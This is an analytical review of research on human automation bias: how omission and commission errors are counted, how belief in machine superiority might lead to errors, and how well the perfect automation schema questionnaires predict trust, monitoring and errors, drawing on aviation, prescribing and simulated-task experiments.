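# Do beliefs in machine superiority predict who makes automation bias errors?

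## Automation bias errors and how they are counted

A decision aid gives a person advice, alerts or a proposed answer while the person keeps the final decision. Examples include cockpit warning displays and AI models that suggest diagnoses to doctors. When these systems are wrong, the people who use them are often wrong too. Psychologists use the term automation bias for cases in which a person relies on the aid's output instead of doing their own checking. The term comes from aviation research, where Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, described automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (a heuristic is a mental shortcut). *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of the same tendency in people using AI, including AI for medical diagnosis.

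Some people believe that computers are more accurate or more objective than humans, and researchers have written questionnaires to measure how strongly a person holds such beliefs. High scorers seem likely to make more automation bias errors, but testing this requires a clear count of the errors, and counting them is harder than it may seem.

An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a doctor prescribes a drug that is dangerous for the patient because the prescribing software raised no alert. A commission error is following wrong advice from the aid, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because a display falsely reports a fire. Recent AI studies mostly measure over-reliance, which means accepting wrong AI output and is close to a commission error. Omission errors have no real counterpart in most of these studies because the AI gives an answer on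 every item.

### The flight-task experiments

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether people miss more events with an automated aid than without one. Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, her final report to NASA's Ames Research Center. Eighty undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol centred on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone, which happened 100 times in all. Half of the students had an automated monitoring aid, a panel that was meant to announce each event and recommend a response. The experimenters warned them that the aid could miss events and give faulty directives, and told them that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid failed to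 announce six events and gave a wrong directive on six others.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). One passage of Skitka's discussion gives the aided group 65% accuracy on these events, but the averages imply 59%. The scoring was lenient, since any button press, even the wrong one, counted as noticing the event. Because both groups faced identical events, the gap of 38 percentage points is an effect of having the aid rather than of general carelessness.

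The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, about 65%, even though accurate instruments contradicted the aid. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six. Skitka offered the 65% as a base rate without a comparison group, reasoning that commission errors are logically possible only when an aid is present. But a student can still press a wrong button unprompted, and a comparison would have shown how often. The group averages suggest that this hardly ever happened here, since the students without an aid handled nearly all of the twelve critical events correctly.

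Relying on the aid produced automation bias errors, but it helped most of the time and improved overall performance. On the 88 events where the aid worked properly, aided students responded correctly 83 times and unaided students 72 times. Over all 100 events, the aided group averaged 88.7 correct responses and the unaided group 83.7.

A second experiment, with 144 students who all had the aid, tested ways of preventing the errors. Some students worked in pairs, some were told they must verify every directive, and some saw the word "Verify" on the screen beside each one. None of these measures made a difference. Explicit training about omission and commission errors lowered commission errors from 3.84 of six under ordinary training to 2.59, but did not change omission errors. Individuals varied widely. Within each training group, the standard deviation of commission errors, roughly the typical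 distance from the average, was between 1.6 and 2.1 on a scale of zero to six. A questionnaire meant to predict who makes these errors would have to account for that variation. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), a press account that draws on an interview with Skitka, mentions innate differences in vigilance as a subject for further research.

### Ways of scoring the errors

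Researchers have since measured reliance on decision aids in different ways, and not all the scores in the table below measure error.

| Score | What the researcher counts | Does it isolate errors that the aid caused? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Share of all final answers that match the aid's | No, it mixes right and wrong advice |
| Switch fraction | Share of first answers that the person changes after seeing the advice | No, a change may be for the better |
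| Wrong advice followed | Share of wrong recommendations that the person accepts | Only next to an unaided comparison |
| Unflagged problems missed | Share of problems without an alert that the person fails to notice | Only next to an unaided comparison |
| Correct-to-wrong switch | Share of correct first answers that the person gives up for the aid's wrong one | Yes, item by item |
| Checking | Whether the person looks at the underlying information | No, it records a step before the error |

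The simplest error score is the share of wrong advice that people follow. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people reviewed plans and drafts written by an AI, and a response counted as over-reliant whenever the person accepted a draft that contained errors. Such a score does not separate reviewers who would have caught the error without the AI from those who would have missed it anyway. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found ten that scored it in this general way, using the advice and the final answer. This method counts a person as over-reliant if they start with a wrong answer, receive wrong advice and end with a wrong answer, although the advice may have changed nothing.

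In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) gave 120 medical students nine patient cases, each with one medicine that the patient should not have. Depending on the case, the software gave correct alerts, gave no alerts, or failed to flag the dangerous medicine and raised a false alarm about a safe one. A reliable drug reference was always available. Students missed the dangerous medicine in 77.8% of cases when the software failed, but they also missed it in 49.1% of cases with no alerts, so the failed aid accounts for about 29 of the 77.8 percentage points. Students made commission errors, withholding the safe medicine, in 64.3% of cases after a false alarm and in 7.4% without one, so the aid caused nearly all of those errors.

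A questionnaire study that used only the raw omission rate in such a task would mostly measure how much pharmacology participants know. If people who know less also tend to believe machines are superior, the belief score would correlate with omissions even if the aid had no effect on anyone.

Counting automation bias errors requires a comparison with unaided performance, which published figures do not always include. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. As *Augmentation or erosion* presents them, these drops start from performance with correct suggestions, which presumably raised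 accuracy, so some of each drop is the loss of that help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) includes an unaided baseline. Seeing the model's answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on items that the model got right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on items that it got wrong. The paper treats this asymmetry as a sign of over-reliance, but people did no worse than the baseline on the items that the model got wrong, so the experiment gives no evidence that the aid caused new errors on average.

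Researchers can get a baseline for each person by asking for an answer before showing the advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) bases its definition of reliance on having the person's own prediction, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collect one. With this first answer, researchers can identify the items on which the person was right and the advice was wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as changing the answer on such an item and correct self-reliance as keeping it. Relative self-reliance is the share of these items on which the person keeps their answer, so someone who keeps six of eight scores 0.75. The score leaves out items on which the first answer and the advice agree, because researchers can't tell whether the advice had any influence.

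Even then, the error rate depends on which cases are in the denominator. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the AI misled teams in a question-answering game in only 1.7% of the cases where they were initially correct. Read literally, that denominator includes all the questions on which the AI was also right and so could not have misled them. If an AI is right nine times in ten, counting only the questions with wrong advice would make the rate about ten times higher.

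The first-answer method also has drawbacks. Someone who would answer 60% of items correctly alone and receives wrong advice on ten supplies about six usable items, and a less able person supplies fewer. Committing to an answer first probably makes people think harder than they would if the advice were already on the screen, so these experiments may understate how often people make automation bias errors in ordinary use.

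People who often follow wrong advice may simply follow all advice often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared several ways of presenting AI advice and found that they changed how often people followed it but not how well people told good advice from bad. Scores on a belief questionnaire could likewise predict only how often people follow advice. A study that reported only the wrong advice people followed would then make high scorers look worse at judging the aid, even though they also followed more right advice.

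Checking, the last row of the table, is whether a person opened the drug reference or looked at the gauge. Recording it gives some insight into how an error came about, and it is the natural measure for accounts that explain automation bias by where people direct their attention. It cannot replace the error count, because some people look at all the information they need and still follow the wrong advice, as Lyell and colleagues note from earlier studies. We also cannot tell from an error count what caused the errors. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" because it assumes one cause for errors that several mechanisms can produce.

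### Trust, use and error

Many studies measure how much people trust a system or how often they take its advice, but not their errors. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) draws the usual distinction between trust, which is an attitude of willingness to be vulnerable to the other party, and reliance, which is acting on the advice. State trust is trust in a particular system at a particular time. A person can trust an aid but seldom use it, or trust it little but use it because the job requires it. Using an aid is an error only when the aid is wrong.

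Early aviation work showed that people's beliefs about automation can differ widely from how they act on it. In a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the cockpit display showed a false engine fire message, and virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots indicated that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running, Aviation Today reported. Similarly, the students in Skitka's study underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at roughly 82% when it was 94%, yet they followed about two thirds of its wrong directives.

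Raees and Papangelis conclude from their review that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. If scores on a belief questionnaire are linked to stated trust or frequent use, that is therefore only weak evidence that they are linked to errors.

### What it means for a questionnaire to predict errors

An individual-difference predictor is a measurement of a person that helps forecast how they will do compared with others. The questionnaires on machine beliefs are meant to work this way. Each person rates a set of statements, and the average of their ratings should help predict their later behaviour.

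The usual measure of the link is the correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1. At 0, the two scores have no straight-line relationship. At 1 or −1, they fall exactly on a straight line, rising together at 1 and moving in opposite directions at −1. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one score that is associated with variation in the other, so an r of 0.3 corresponds to 9%.

In Skitka's first experiment, for example, she asked the students with the aid after the flights whether it had helped them respond more accurately. Among the 39 students in the analysis, agreement correlated at 0.44 with omission errors and at 0.59 with commission errors, accounting for about 19% and 35% of the variation. Students who estimated that the aid had given more wrong directives made fewer errors of both kinds, with correlations of −0.35 and −0.44. Skitka's text describes this last result as if students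 who thought the aid most reliable had made the fewest errors, but the signs in her table show the opposite.

These correlations are large for this kind of research, and there are good reasons not to expect ones as large from a general belief scale. With 39 people the estimates are imprecise, and the standard 95% interval around 0.44 runs from roughly 0.14 to 0.66. The students also answered after the task, about the aid they had just used. A student who noticed the wrong directives would both follow fewer of them and report more of them, so the behaviour may have shaped the opinion. This effect cannot raise the correlation for a questionnaire about machines in general that people complete before they see the aid.

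Criterion validity is how well a scale's scores relate to the outcome the scale is meant to predict, and researchers normally report it as a correlation (r). It is specific to each outcome, so a scale may have good criterion validity for state trust and none for commission errors.

Internal consistency, or alpha, measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how well the items of a questionnaire agree with one another, and about 0.70 is the usual minimum. Skitka's measure of belief in the aid's helpfulness had an alpha of 0.95, but a high value is unsurprising because the measure consisted of two nearly identical sentences, one about the map task and one about the gauges. A high alpha does not show that a scale predicts anything, but a low alpha weakens correlations because random noise in the scores pulls them towards zero. An error count based on only six opportunities adds more noise.

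## How a belief could turn into an error

In the proposed chain, a doctor's general belief that software is more reliable than people could lead to an error in several steps. She first has to extend the belief to the particular prescribing system she uses, which gives her high state trust in it. That trust then has to reduce her checking, so that she stops opening the drug reference. Finally, the system has to raise no alert for a dangerous medicine, which she then prescribes.

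People also make these errors for reasons unrelated to their beliefs about machines. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) uses three explanations that Mosier and Skitka proposed. People may follow an aid to save mental effort, because they regard it as an authority, or because they feel less responsible when a machine shares the task. Only the authority explanation involves a belief that the machine is better. A tired doctor, for example, may skip checking the drug reference without having any opinion about software.

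Each step from belief to error is only loosely connected to the next. A general belief in machine superiority should matter most when a person is new to an aid and knows little about it, and experience with the aid probably replaces much of that belief over time. High trust in the aid may also not be enough to make a person rely on it, because people compare the aid with themselves. Dzindolet and colleagues argue that an estimate of an aid's reliability only has meaning against some standard, and they expect use to depend on the difference between the aid's reliability and the person's own. By this account, someone who thinks highly of machines but even more highly of their own ability at the task would have no reason to defer to the aid.

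The link from trust to behaviour is also imperfect. Lee and See (2004) conclude in *Trust in Automation* that people tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they do not, but that trust "guides – but does not completely determine – reliance". In experiments by Lee and Moray, people ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant and could freely switch each of its three subsystems between manual and automatic control. One subsystem failed periodically, which should have lowered their trust and led them to switch. They rarely switched, even straight after a failure.

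Finally, skipping a check does no harm when the aid is right, which is most of the time.

### Why the correlation shrinks along the chain

If each step in a chain affects only the next one, and all the relationships are straight lines, the correlation between the two ends is the product of the correlations in between:

r(belief, errors) = r(belief, trust) × r(trust, less checking) × r(less checking, errors)

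If the three correlations on the right were 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, their product would be 0.06. These numbers are invented, but psychologists would consider all three respectable. We would expect a person whose belief score is one standard deviation above average to be 0.4 standard deviations above average in trust, 0.12 in the tendency to skip checks (0.3 × 0.4), and 0.06 in errors (0.5 × 0.12). In Skitka's flight task, where the standard deviation of commission errors was around two, this comes to roughly an eighth of one error out of six opportunities.

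In this example, the same questionnaire would correlate at 0.4 with state trust, so a researcher who measured only trust could reasonably call the questionnaire a good predictor. Even if all three links had correlations of 0.6, their product would be only about 0.22.

The product rule gives the whole correlation only if belief has no other way of affecting errors. If strong believers also dismissed contrary evidence after checking everything, belief would have a second path to errors that doesn't go through checking. An effect of 0.10 along this path would raise the total in the example from 0.06 to 0.16, and an effect in the opposite direction would lower it. The size of the correlation we should expect therefore depends on how people come to follow wrong advice.

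### Three routes to a commission error

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed in 2010 that complacency and most automation bias result from how people direct their attention. In their account, people who work with automation give less attention to whatever it covers, and how much less depends on a combination of personal, situational and system factors. A general belief about machines is only one of the personal factors.

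Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested how this withdrawal leads to commission errors. They trained engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When an alarm signalled a fault, the student had to diagnose it and order the right repair. An aid offered a diagnosis, which the student could verify by clicking on tank levels, flow readings and graphs. Each reading stayed visible for ten seconds, so the computer's log showed what each student had looked at. The experimenters told the students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable and that they should check every diagnosis.

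In the first experiment, 42 students worked with one of three versions of the aid. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one, which 18 of the students followed. Of 14 students who had no aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the aid caused nearly all of these errors.

The log shows that seven of the 18 students who missed the wrong diagnosis had not opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. The other 11 had, so their errors did not come simply from not checking. The students who caught the wrong diagnosis had spent longer on each reading than they usually did, presumably because something did not fit. The students who missed it spent about as long as they did on any other fault.

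The experimenters ran a second experiment, with 88 students, to find out what the full checkers had been thinking. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the final, wrong diagnosis, they stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had followed the diagnosis, in three ways.

| Route | What the student did | Students (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete checking | Did not open all the readings needed to test the diagnosis | 6 |
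| Looking without seeing | Opened all the readings but could not report correctly what they showed | 4 |
| Discounting contrary information | Knew what the readings showed and followed the aid anyway | 1 |

Three of the four students who looked without seeing reported that the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid's diagnosis had been correct. It was much lower. Memory lapses alone do not explain this, since only four of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

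A belief in machine superiority could plausibly make incomplete checking more likely, because someone who expects the aid to be right will see less point in opening the readings. But the effort of checking matters too. In the first experiment, students completed 97.6% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complex, and the drop was largest with the most automated aid. Most people probably skip some checks when checking is laborious, whatever they think of machines.

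We would expect a belief to affect discounting most directly, because the person has two conflicting sources and must decide which to believe. But in the life-support task both sources were machines, so a student who thinks machines are better than people has no obvious reason to prefer the aid to a flow meter. In the AI experiments that ask for the person's own answer first, the choice is between human and machine. I would therefore expect general beliefs to predict errors better in those experiments, where discounting may well be far more common than one in eleven.

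A belief's influence is less obvious when someone looks at a gauge but doesn't take in the reading. Perhaps a person who expects the gauge to confirm what the machine said reads it less carefully. It could equally be that anyone who has done the same check 20 times stops paying attention to it. If so, a questionnaire about beliefs in machine superiority would not identify the people at risk.

The three routes apply to commission errors. Omission errors seem closest to incomplete checking, because a person who assumes the aid will flag every problem has no reason to look for unflagged ones.

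Almost all the students who had not already experienced a failure neglected some checking, but only a minority followed the wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues conclude from this that some people are more prone to automation bias than others. This is weak evidence for a stable trait, because each student faced only one wrong diagnosis, and one yes-or-no result cannot distinguish a person prone to the error from one who was unlucky that day.

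### Before and after the first visible failure

In psychology, a schema is a set of expectations that a person brings to a new situation. The perfect automation schema combines the belief that automation performs almost perfectly with little forgiveness when it fails. Until the aid visibly fails, a person with this schema should trust it more than other people do, check it less and follow more of its wrong advice. A visible failure contradicts their expectation, so they should then lose more trust than someone who expected occasional mistakes. After that, they should follow less of the aid's advice, whether right or wrong.

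The idea grew out of experiments by Mary Dzindolet, Hall Beck and colleagues in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post in Oklahoma. Each slide appeared for about three quarters of a second, and roughly half contained a soldier. A computer routine called the contrast detector also gave an answer of "present" or "absent" for each slide.

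In one experiment in the 2001 report, Dzindolet and colleagues showed students the detector's verdict before the students gave their own. They told the students that the detector was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Students' probability of error averaged 0.27 on slides where the detector was wrong and 0.13 on slides where it was right, and the detector's reliability made no difference to this pattern. The researchers concluded that students were more inclined to rely on the detector too much than too little.

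I think this reads too much into the figures. The experiment as reported has no unaided group, so some of the 0.27 may have occurred without the detector. The two figures also apply to very different numbers of slides, so if we treat them as simple error rates, a student with a 90% reliable detector would make about five mistakes on the 20 slides where it was wrong and about 23 on the 180 where it was right.

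In other experiments, students saw the detector's verdict on each slide only after giving their own answer and a confidence rating. At the end, each student chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the detector's on ten randomly chosen slides, earning 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer. Among students told that the detector had done far better than they had, 81% still chose their own answers. In one of these experiments, 23% of the students wrote that they ignored the detector because they trusted it less than they trusted themselves.

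Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the fact that students relied too much on the detector in the first design and too little in the second to the order of presentation. But the second design also replaced 200 separate decisions with a single choice about payment, and people may prefer to be paid for their own work. Students who saw the verdict after committing to an answer could also have taken each disagreement as the detector's mistake.

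In 2002, Dzindolet's group reported that students said they expected more of automated aids than of human ones, but were more likely to ignore good advice from an automated aid. The group proposed the perfect automation schema to explain the discrepancy. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reported three more studies using the soldier task. Students at first considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the experimenters explained why it might err. The explanation raised trust and reliance even when they were not warranted.

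These results show how students reacted on average, but not whether some people hold the schema more strongly than others. The questionnaires based on the schema are meant to measure that difference.

In the second life-support experiment, Manzey and colleagues asked students to rate their trust on a ten-point scale and found a similar drop after a failure. Trust rose while the aid worked, then fell after the first wrong diagnosis to slightly below where it had started. Among students who saw a failure at the very beginning, trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover from that one mistake. Even as their trust recovered, these students kept opening 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for students who had seen no failure. When the aid failed at the end, 4.5% of the students who had seen the early failure followed it, compared with 20.4% of those who had not seen it fail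 before.

The experimenters assigned students to the groups at random, so this was an effect of experience on students in general. If the schema account is right, the effect should be larger for people who expect near-perfection from the aid. A study that adds up errors over a whole session could then miss the influence of belief. Suppose the aid gives ten pieces of wrong advice, five before a person notices the first failure and five after. A firm believer accepts 70% of them before and 30% after, which makes five errors. Someone with moderate expectations accepts half throughout and also makes five. Belief affects errors in both periods but has no relationship with the total.

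The schema's effect also depends on whether people can see the automation's failures. A person who follows wrong advice without checking and gets no feedback never learns that it was wrong, so they have no reason to trust the automation less. The schema should therefore predict more commission errors throughout an experiment without feedback, but should soon predict fewer if people get feedback after every case.

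### Accepting more advice and judging advice better

Commission errors depend on how much advice a person accepts and how well they tell right advice from wrong. For example, three people might each receive advice on 100 yes-or-no cases from an aid that is right on 90 of them.

| Person | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Commission errors | Good suggestions rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
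| X | 97% | 80% | 8.0 | 2.7 | 1.04 |
| Y | 80% | 42% | 4.2 | 18.0 | 1.04 |
| Z | 97% | 42% | 4.2 | 2.7 | 2.08 |

The last column is d′ (pronounced "d prime"), a measure from signal detection theory of how well a person tells right advice from wrong. To calculate it, we convert each acceptance rate into a position on the standard bell curve and take the difference. For X, 97% corresponds to 1.88 standard deviations above the middle and 80% to 0.84, so d′ is 1.04. For Y, 80% corresponds to 0.84 and 42% to −0.20, so d′ is again 1.04. A person who accepted right and wrong advice equally often would score zero.

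X and Y are therefore about equally good at telling wrong advice from right, but X is more willing to accept advice overall. X makes nearly twice as many commission errors as Y, while Y rejects almost seven times as many good suggestions. Because these are yes-or-no cases, rejecting a right answer means giving a wrong one, so X makes 10.7 mistakes in total and Y makes 22.2, compared with ten for someone who accepted everything.

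Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, a person with a d′ of 1.04 would make at least about 9.8 mistakes, barely fewer than ten, however willing they were to accept advice. Z makes only 6.9 because Z accepts as much correct advice as X and as little incorrect advice as Y.

People using an automated aid often perform worse than they could if they combined its judgement well with their own. Bartlett and McCarley start from this finding in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, where they compare people using a 93% reliable aid with seven statistical models of how a person might combine the two judgements.

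A belief that machines are superior should mostly move a person between Y and X, because it is about advice in general and does not help them tell which of the 100 recommendations are wrong. Effortful thinking should move a person towards Z, because people discover that a recommendation does not fit a case by working through the case. Need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys and seeks effortful thinking, should therefore predict discrimination better than beliefs about machines do.

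Willingness to accept advice and the ability to tell right advice from wrong are not fully separate, because checking can affect both. If strong believers skip the readings that would expose a wrong diagnosis, they become worse at telling right advice from wrong as well as more willing to accept advice. Testing this requires acceptance rates for right and wrong advice from the same people.

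## The perfect automation schema scales

For more than ten years after Dzindolet's group proposed the perfect automation schema, researchers had no way to measure how strongly a person held it. *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (Merritt, Unnerstall and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first questionnaire, in which people rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Its two parts match the two halves of the schema. High expectations measures how accurate a person expects automation to be, with statements such as "Automated systems can always be counted on to make accurate decisions." All-or-none thinking measures the belief that automation either works perfectly or is broken, with statements such as "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken."

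Neither of these statements mentions people. Someone could agree that automated systems are always accurate and believe the same of experienced doctors, so a high score does not show that they think machines are better than humans. The high expectations scale therefore measures only beliefs about automation, while Dzindolet and colleagues thought the decisive factor was how people compare the aid with themselves.

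### Trust before and after an error

In two studies, Merritt and colleagues had participants fill in the questionnaire, work with automated aids that sometimes made mistakes, and report their trust. Participants who scored high on all-or-none thinking lost more trust after the aids' errors, but high expectations were not significantly linked to the loss of trust. Scores for high expectations and all-or-none thinking were only weakly related. The researchers concluded that the questionnaire probably measures two separate beliefs, and that all-or-none thinking may be the better measure of the schema.

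This result fits poorly with the theory behind the scale. If trust falls because an error contradicts what a person expected, high expectations should predict the loss. Chance alone could also produce that link, since people who start with unusually high trust tend to give ratings closer to the average the second time. A belief about what an error means predicted the loss instead. Someone who thinks a single error shows that a machine is broken has a reason to stop trusting it, whatever she expected beforehand.

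Another research team later reported what looks like the opposite pattern. They ran two experiments with a human-robot interaction simulator and surveyed F-16 pilots about the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes control of the aircraft when it is about to hit the ground. In all three studies, people with high expectations trusted the machine more, but all-or-none thinking had no such relationship with trust.

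The findings are compatible because one team measured changes in trust and the other measured its level. Suppose a person with high expectations rates their trust in a machine at 8 out of 10 before it makes an error and 7 afterwards, while a person with low expectations goes from 6 to 5. The first person trusts the machine more both times, but each person's rating falls by one point. Someone who thinks in all-or-none terms might start with an ordinary rating of 6 and fall to 3.

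Whether all-or-none thinking predicts trust should therefore depend on whether people have seen the machine fail before they rate it. The pilots rated a safety system that steps in only in an emergency, and most had presumably never seen it fail. The simulator experiments are harder to explain this way, because people in such experiments often do see errors. All-or-none thinking may have a weak effect that shows up only when researchers measure the drop in trust directly.

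If this reading is right, people with high expectations should make more commission errors, and people who think in all-or-none terms should make fewer once the aid has visibly failed. Adding the two parts into one score could then hide both effects. For example, if the two parts had the same spread and correlated at 0.10 and −0.10 with a person's errors over a session, the combined score would correlate at zero.

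### Problems with the questionnaire in a sample of 475

Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, used the questionnaire again to check that their new measure of complacency potential, a person's general tendency to monitor automation too little, captured something different. They analyzed answers from 475 online workers after removing 25 others whose answers looked careless or extreme.

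As in 2015, the reverse-worded statements, with which a high scorer should disagree, worked badly, and the researchers dropped them. The statistics they report imply that seven of the ten statements remained, so probably three or four for each part. The internal consistency (alpha) of these short scales was 0.69 for high expectations and 0.64 for all-or-none thinking, both below the usual minimum of 0.70. *How the guideline works*, the HRI Scale Database's guide to choosing questionnaires for research on human-robot interaction, sets a stricter minimum of 0.80 but warns against discarding a scale for missing a single threshold.

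The alphas are low partly because the scales are short. Alpha rises with the number of statements because the random noise in individual answers averages out. With twice as many statements of the same quality, the two alphas would be about 0.82 and 0.78. The six-statement scale for propensity to trust in the same survey had an alpha of 0.89, but the answers to its statements were also more strongly correlated, so length explains only some of the difference.

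Merritt and colleagues also tested whether two underlying beliefs could explain the correlations among people's answers to the schema questionnaire. The CFI, a common index of fit, is 1 when a model reproduces the correlations perfectly and 0 when it does no better than assuming the answers are unrelated. Researchers usually want about 0.95. The two-belief model scored 0.86, while a one-belief model of answers about propensity to trust scored 0.98. Answers to the schema questionnaire evidently reflected something besides the two beliefs it is meant to measure.

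The correlation between high expectations and all-or-none thinking also varied across samples. It was 0.05 and 0.38 in the 2015 samples and 0.60 in 2019. These estimates have random noise removed, and the raw scores in 2019 correlated at only 0.38. A correlation of 0.60 makes it more reasonable to treat the two beliefs as sides of one schema, but at 0.05 they are unrelated and very few people would hold both strongly.

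It is not clear which is closer to the truth. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which may have distorted the results. Without the reverse-worded statements, such people would score high on both parts, making the parts seem more closely related than they are. But the researchers dropped those statements in 2015 too, so this cannot explain the increase unless the online workers of 2019 were more inclined to agree with everything. The two beliefs may go together in some groups and not in others.

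### Expectations and stated monitoring

The 2019 survey also shows how these beliefs relate to how often people say they would check automation. Respondents imagined being very busy in five situations involving automation, such as riding in a self-driving car or using the autopilot of a passenger jet full of people. They rated how often they would monitor the system in each, from 1 (never) to 5 (constantly). The average answer was 3.75.

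| Scale | What a high scorer tends to believe | Alpha | Correlation with stated monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| New monitoring scale | Watching automation is mostly unnecessary | 0.77 | −0.38 |
| High expectations | Automation is always accurate | 0.69 | −0.25 |
| Propensity to trust machines | Machines in general deserve trust | 0.89 | −0.15 |
| All-or-none thinking | A system that makes an error is broken | 0.64 | −0.09 |
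| Old complacency scale (1993) | Particular automated devices are safe and reliable | 0.74 | −0.08 |
| New workload scale | Busy people should hand tasks to automation | 0.84 | −0.07 |
| Preference for multitasking | Switching between tasks is enjoyable | 0.93 | 0.00 |

Only the first three correlations are statistically distinguishable from zero. They are negative, which means that people with higher scores said they would monitor less. Merritt and colleagues call the outcome "hypothetical complacency" and describe its direction inconsistently. They write in their results that people with higher scores on the new monitoring scale were less complacent, but in their discussion that these people had less preference for monitoring.

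The wording of the questions shows that the discussion is right. The outcome runs from "never" to "constantly", so a higher number means more monitoring. On the new monitoring scale, people score higher if they agree that constant monitoring is a waste of time, and lower if they agree that they watch automation carefully for errors. High scorers therefore see little point in watching, so it makes sense that they would say they'd watch less. If the outcome ran the other way, the average of 3.75 would mean that most people would seldom monitor a self-driving car or an airliner's autopilot. The abstract also gives the monitoring scale's correlation as −0.42, but that is a regression coefficient, and the correlation is −0.38.

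The high expectations scale accounts for about 6% of the variation in stated monitoring. With 475 people, the estimate is fairly precise, and the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.16 to −0.33. In a regression with all five existing scales, high expectations was the only one with a significant link to stated monitoring. People who scored one point higher on its five-point scale said they would monitor about 0.27 points less, with the other scores held constant. Propensity to trust came close to significance, at 0.12 points.

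The comparison suggests that checking has more to do with how accurate people expect automation to be than with how much they generally trust machines. Many people who trust machines may still think it sensible to check them. High expectations was the better predictor despite having a lower alpha than propensity to trust, which makes the result a little more impressive. The five existing scales together accounted for only about 6% of the variation, and adding the two new scales raised this to 16%.

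Most of that increase came from the new monitoring scale, but this result is less informative than it looks because one of the scale's items is nearly the same question as the outcome. The item is about being likely to watch automation carefully for errors even when one has a lot to do, and the outcome is how often respondents say they would monitor automation when busy. The correlation therefore partly measures whether people answer consistently. The statements about the accuracy of automation do not mention monitoring, so −0.25 is a respectable result for them.

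However, nobody in this survey actually monitored anything. Respondents answered every question in one sitting, so a wish to appear consistent may have strengthened the correlations. Merritt and colleagues point out that people do not always behave as they say they would, and that they might monitor more when the stakes are real. If nearly everyone monitors closely, a questionnaire has little variation to predict. The students in Manzey's life-support experiments, who had time to check and were told to do so, opened well over 90% of the readings they needed.

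If people monitored exactly as they said they would, and a tendency to skip checks correlated at 0.5 with errors, as in the invented example in the previous section, the figure of 0.25 for high expectations would imply a correlation with errors of roughly 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.13, through checking. Real monitoring probably follows stated monitoring only loosely, so the true correlation through checking would be lower.

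All-or-none thinking correlated at only −0.09 with stated monitoring, and it added nothing to the other scales in the regression, where its coefficient was −0.01. The 2015 results would lead us to expect this, because the imagined situations involved no failure, and a belief about what failure means gives a person no particular reason to watch more or less until one happens. All-or-none thinking, which Merritt and colleagues thought the better measure of the schema, therefore has no clear relationship with the monitoring that would prevent a person's first commission error.

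### The updated scale

Gibson, Capiola and colleagues (2023) tried to fix the old scale's low internal consistency in *Construction and validation of an updated perfect automation schema (uPAS) scale*. They wrote new statements for both parts of the schema and tested how the answers grouped. In a second study, they confirmed the grouping and compared the updated scale with the old one. The updated scale had acceptable reliability in both studies.

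Gibson and colleagues found that the updated parts of the scale predicted three outcomes about as well as the original parts did: how trustworthy people thought a system was, how willing they were to rely on it, and whether they endorsed its use.

A noisy scale weakens correlations, but only moderately. If the updated high expectations part had an alpha of 0.85 instead of 0.69, we would expect a correlation of 0.25 to rise only to about 0.28. Reliably detecting a gain that small would take thousands of respondents. The updated scale is still the better choice for new research, because a researcher who finds no link with errors can be more confident that poor measurement is not the reason. But the original scale's low alpha is probably not the main reason its predictions were weak.

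The three outcomes that Gibson and colleagues used are all attitudes or intentions, so the validation leaves open whether the scale predicts errors.

### Trust in a robot that lets its partner down

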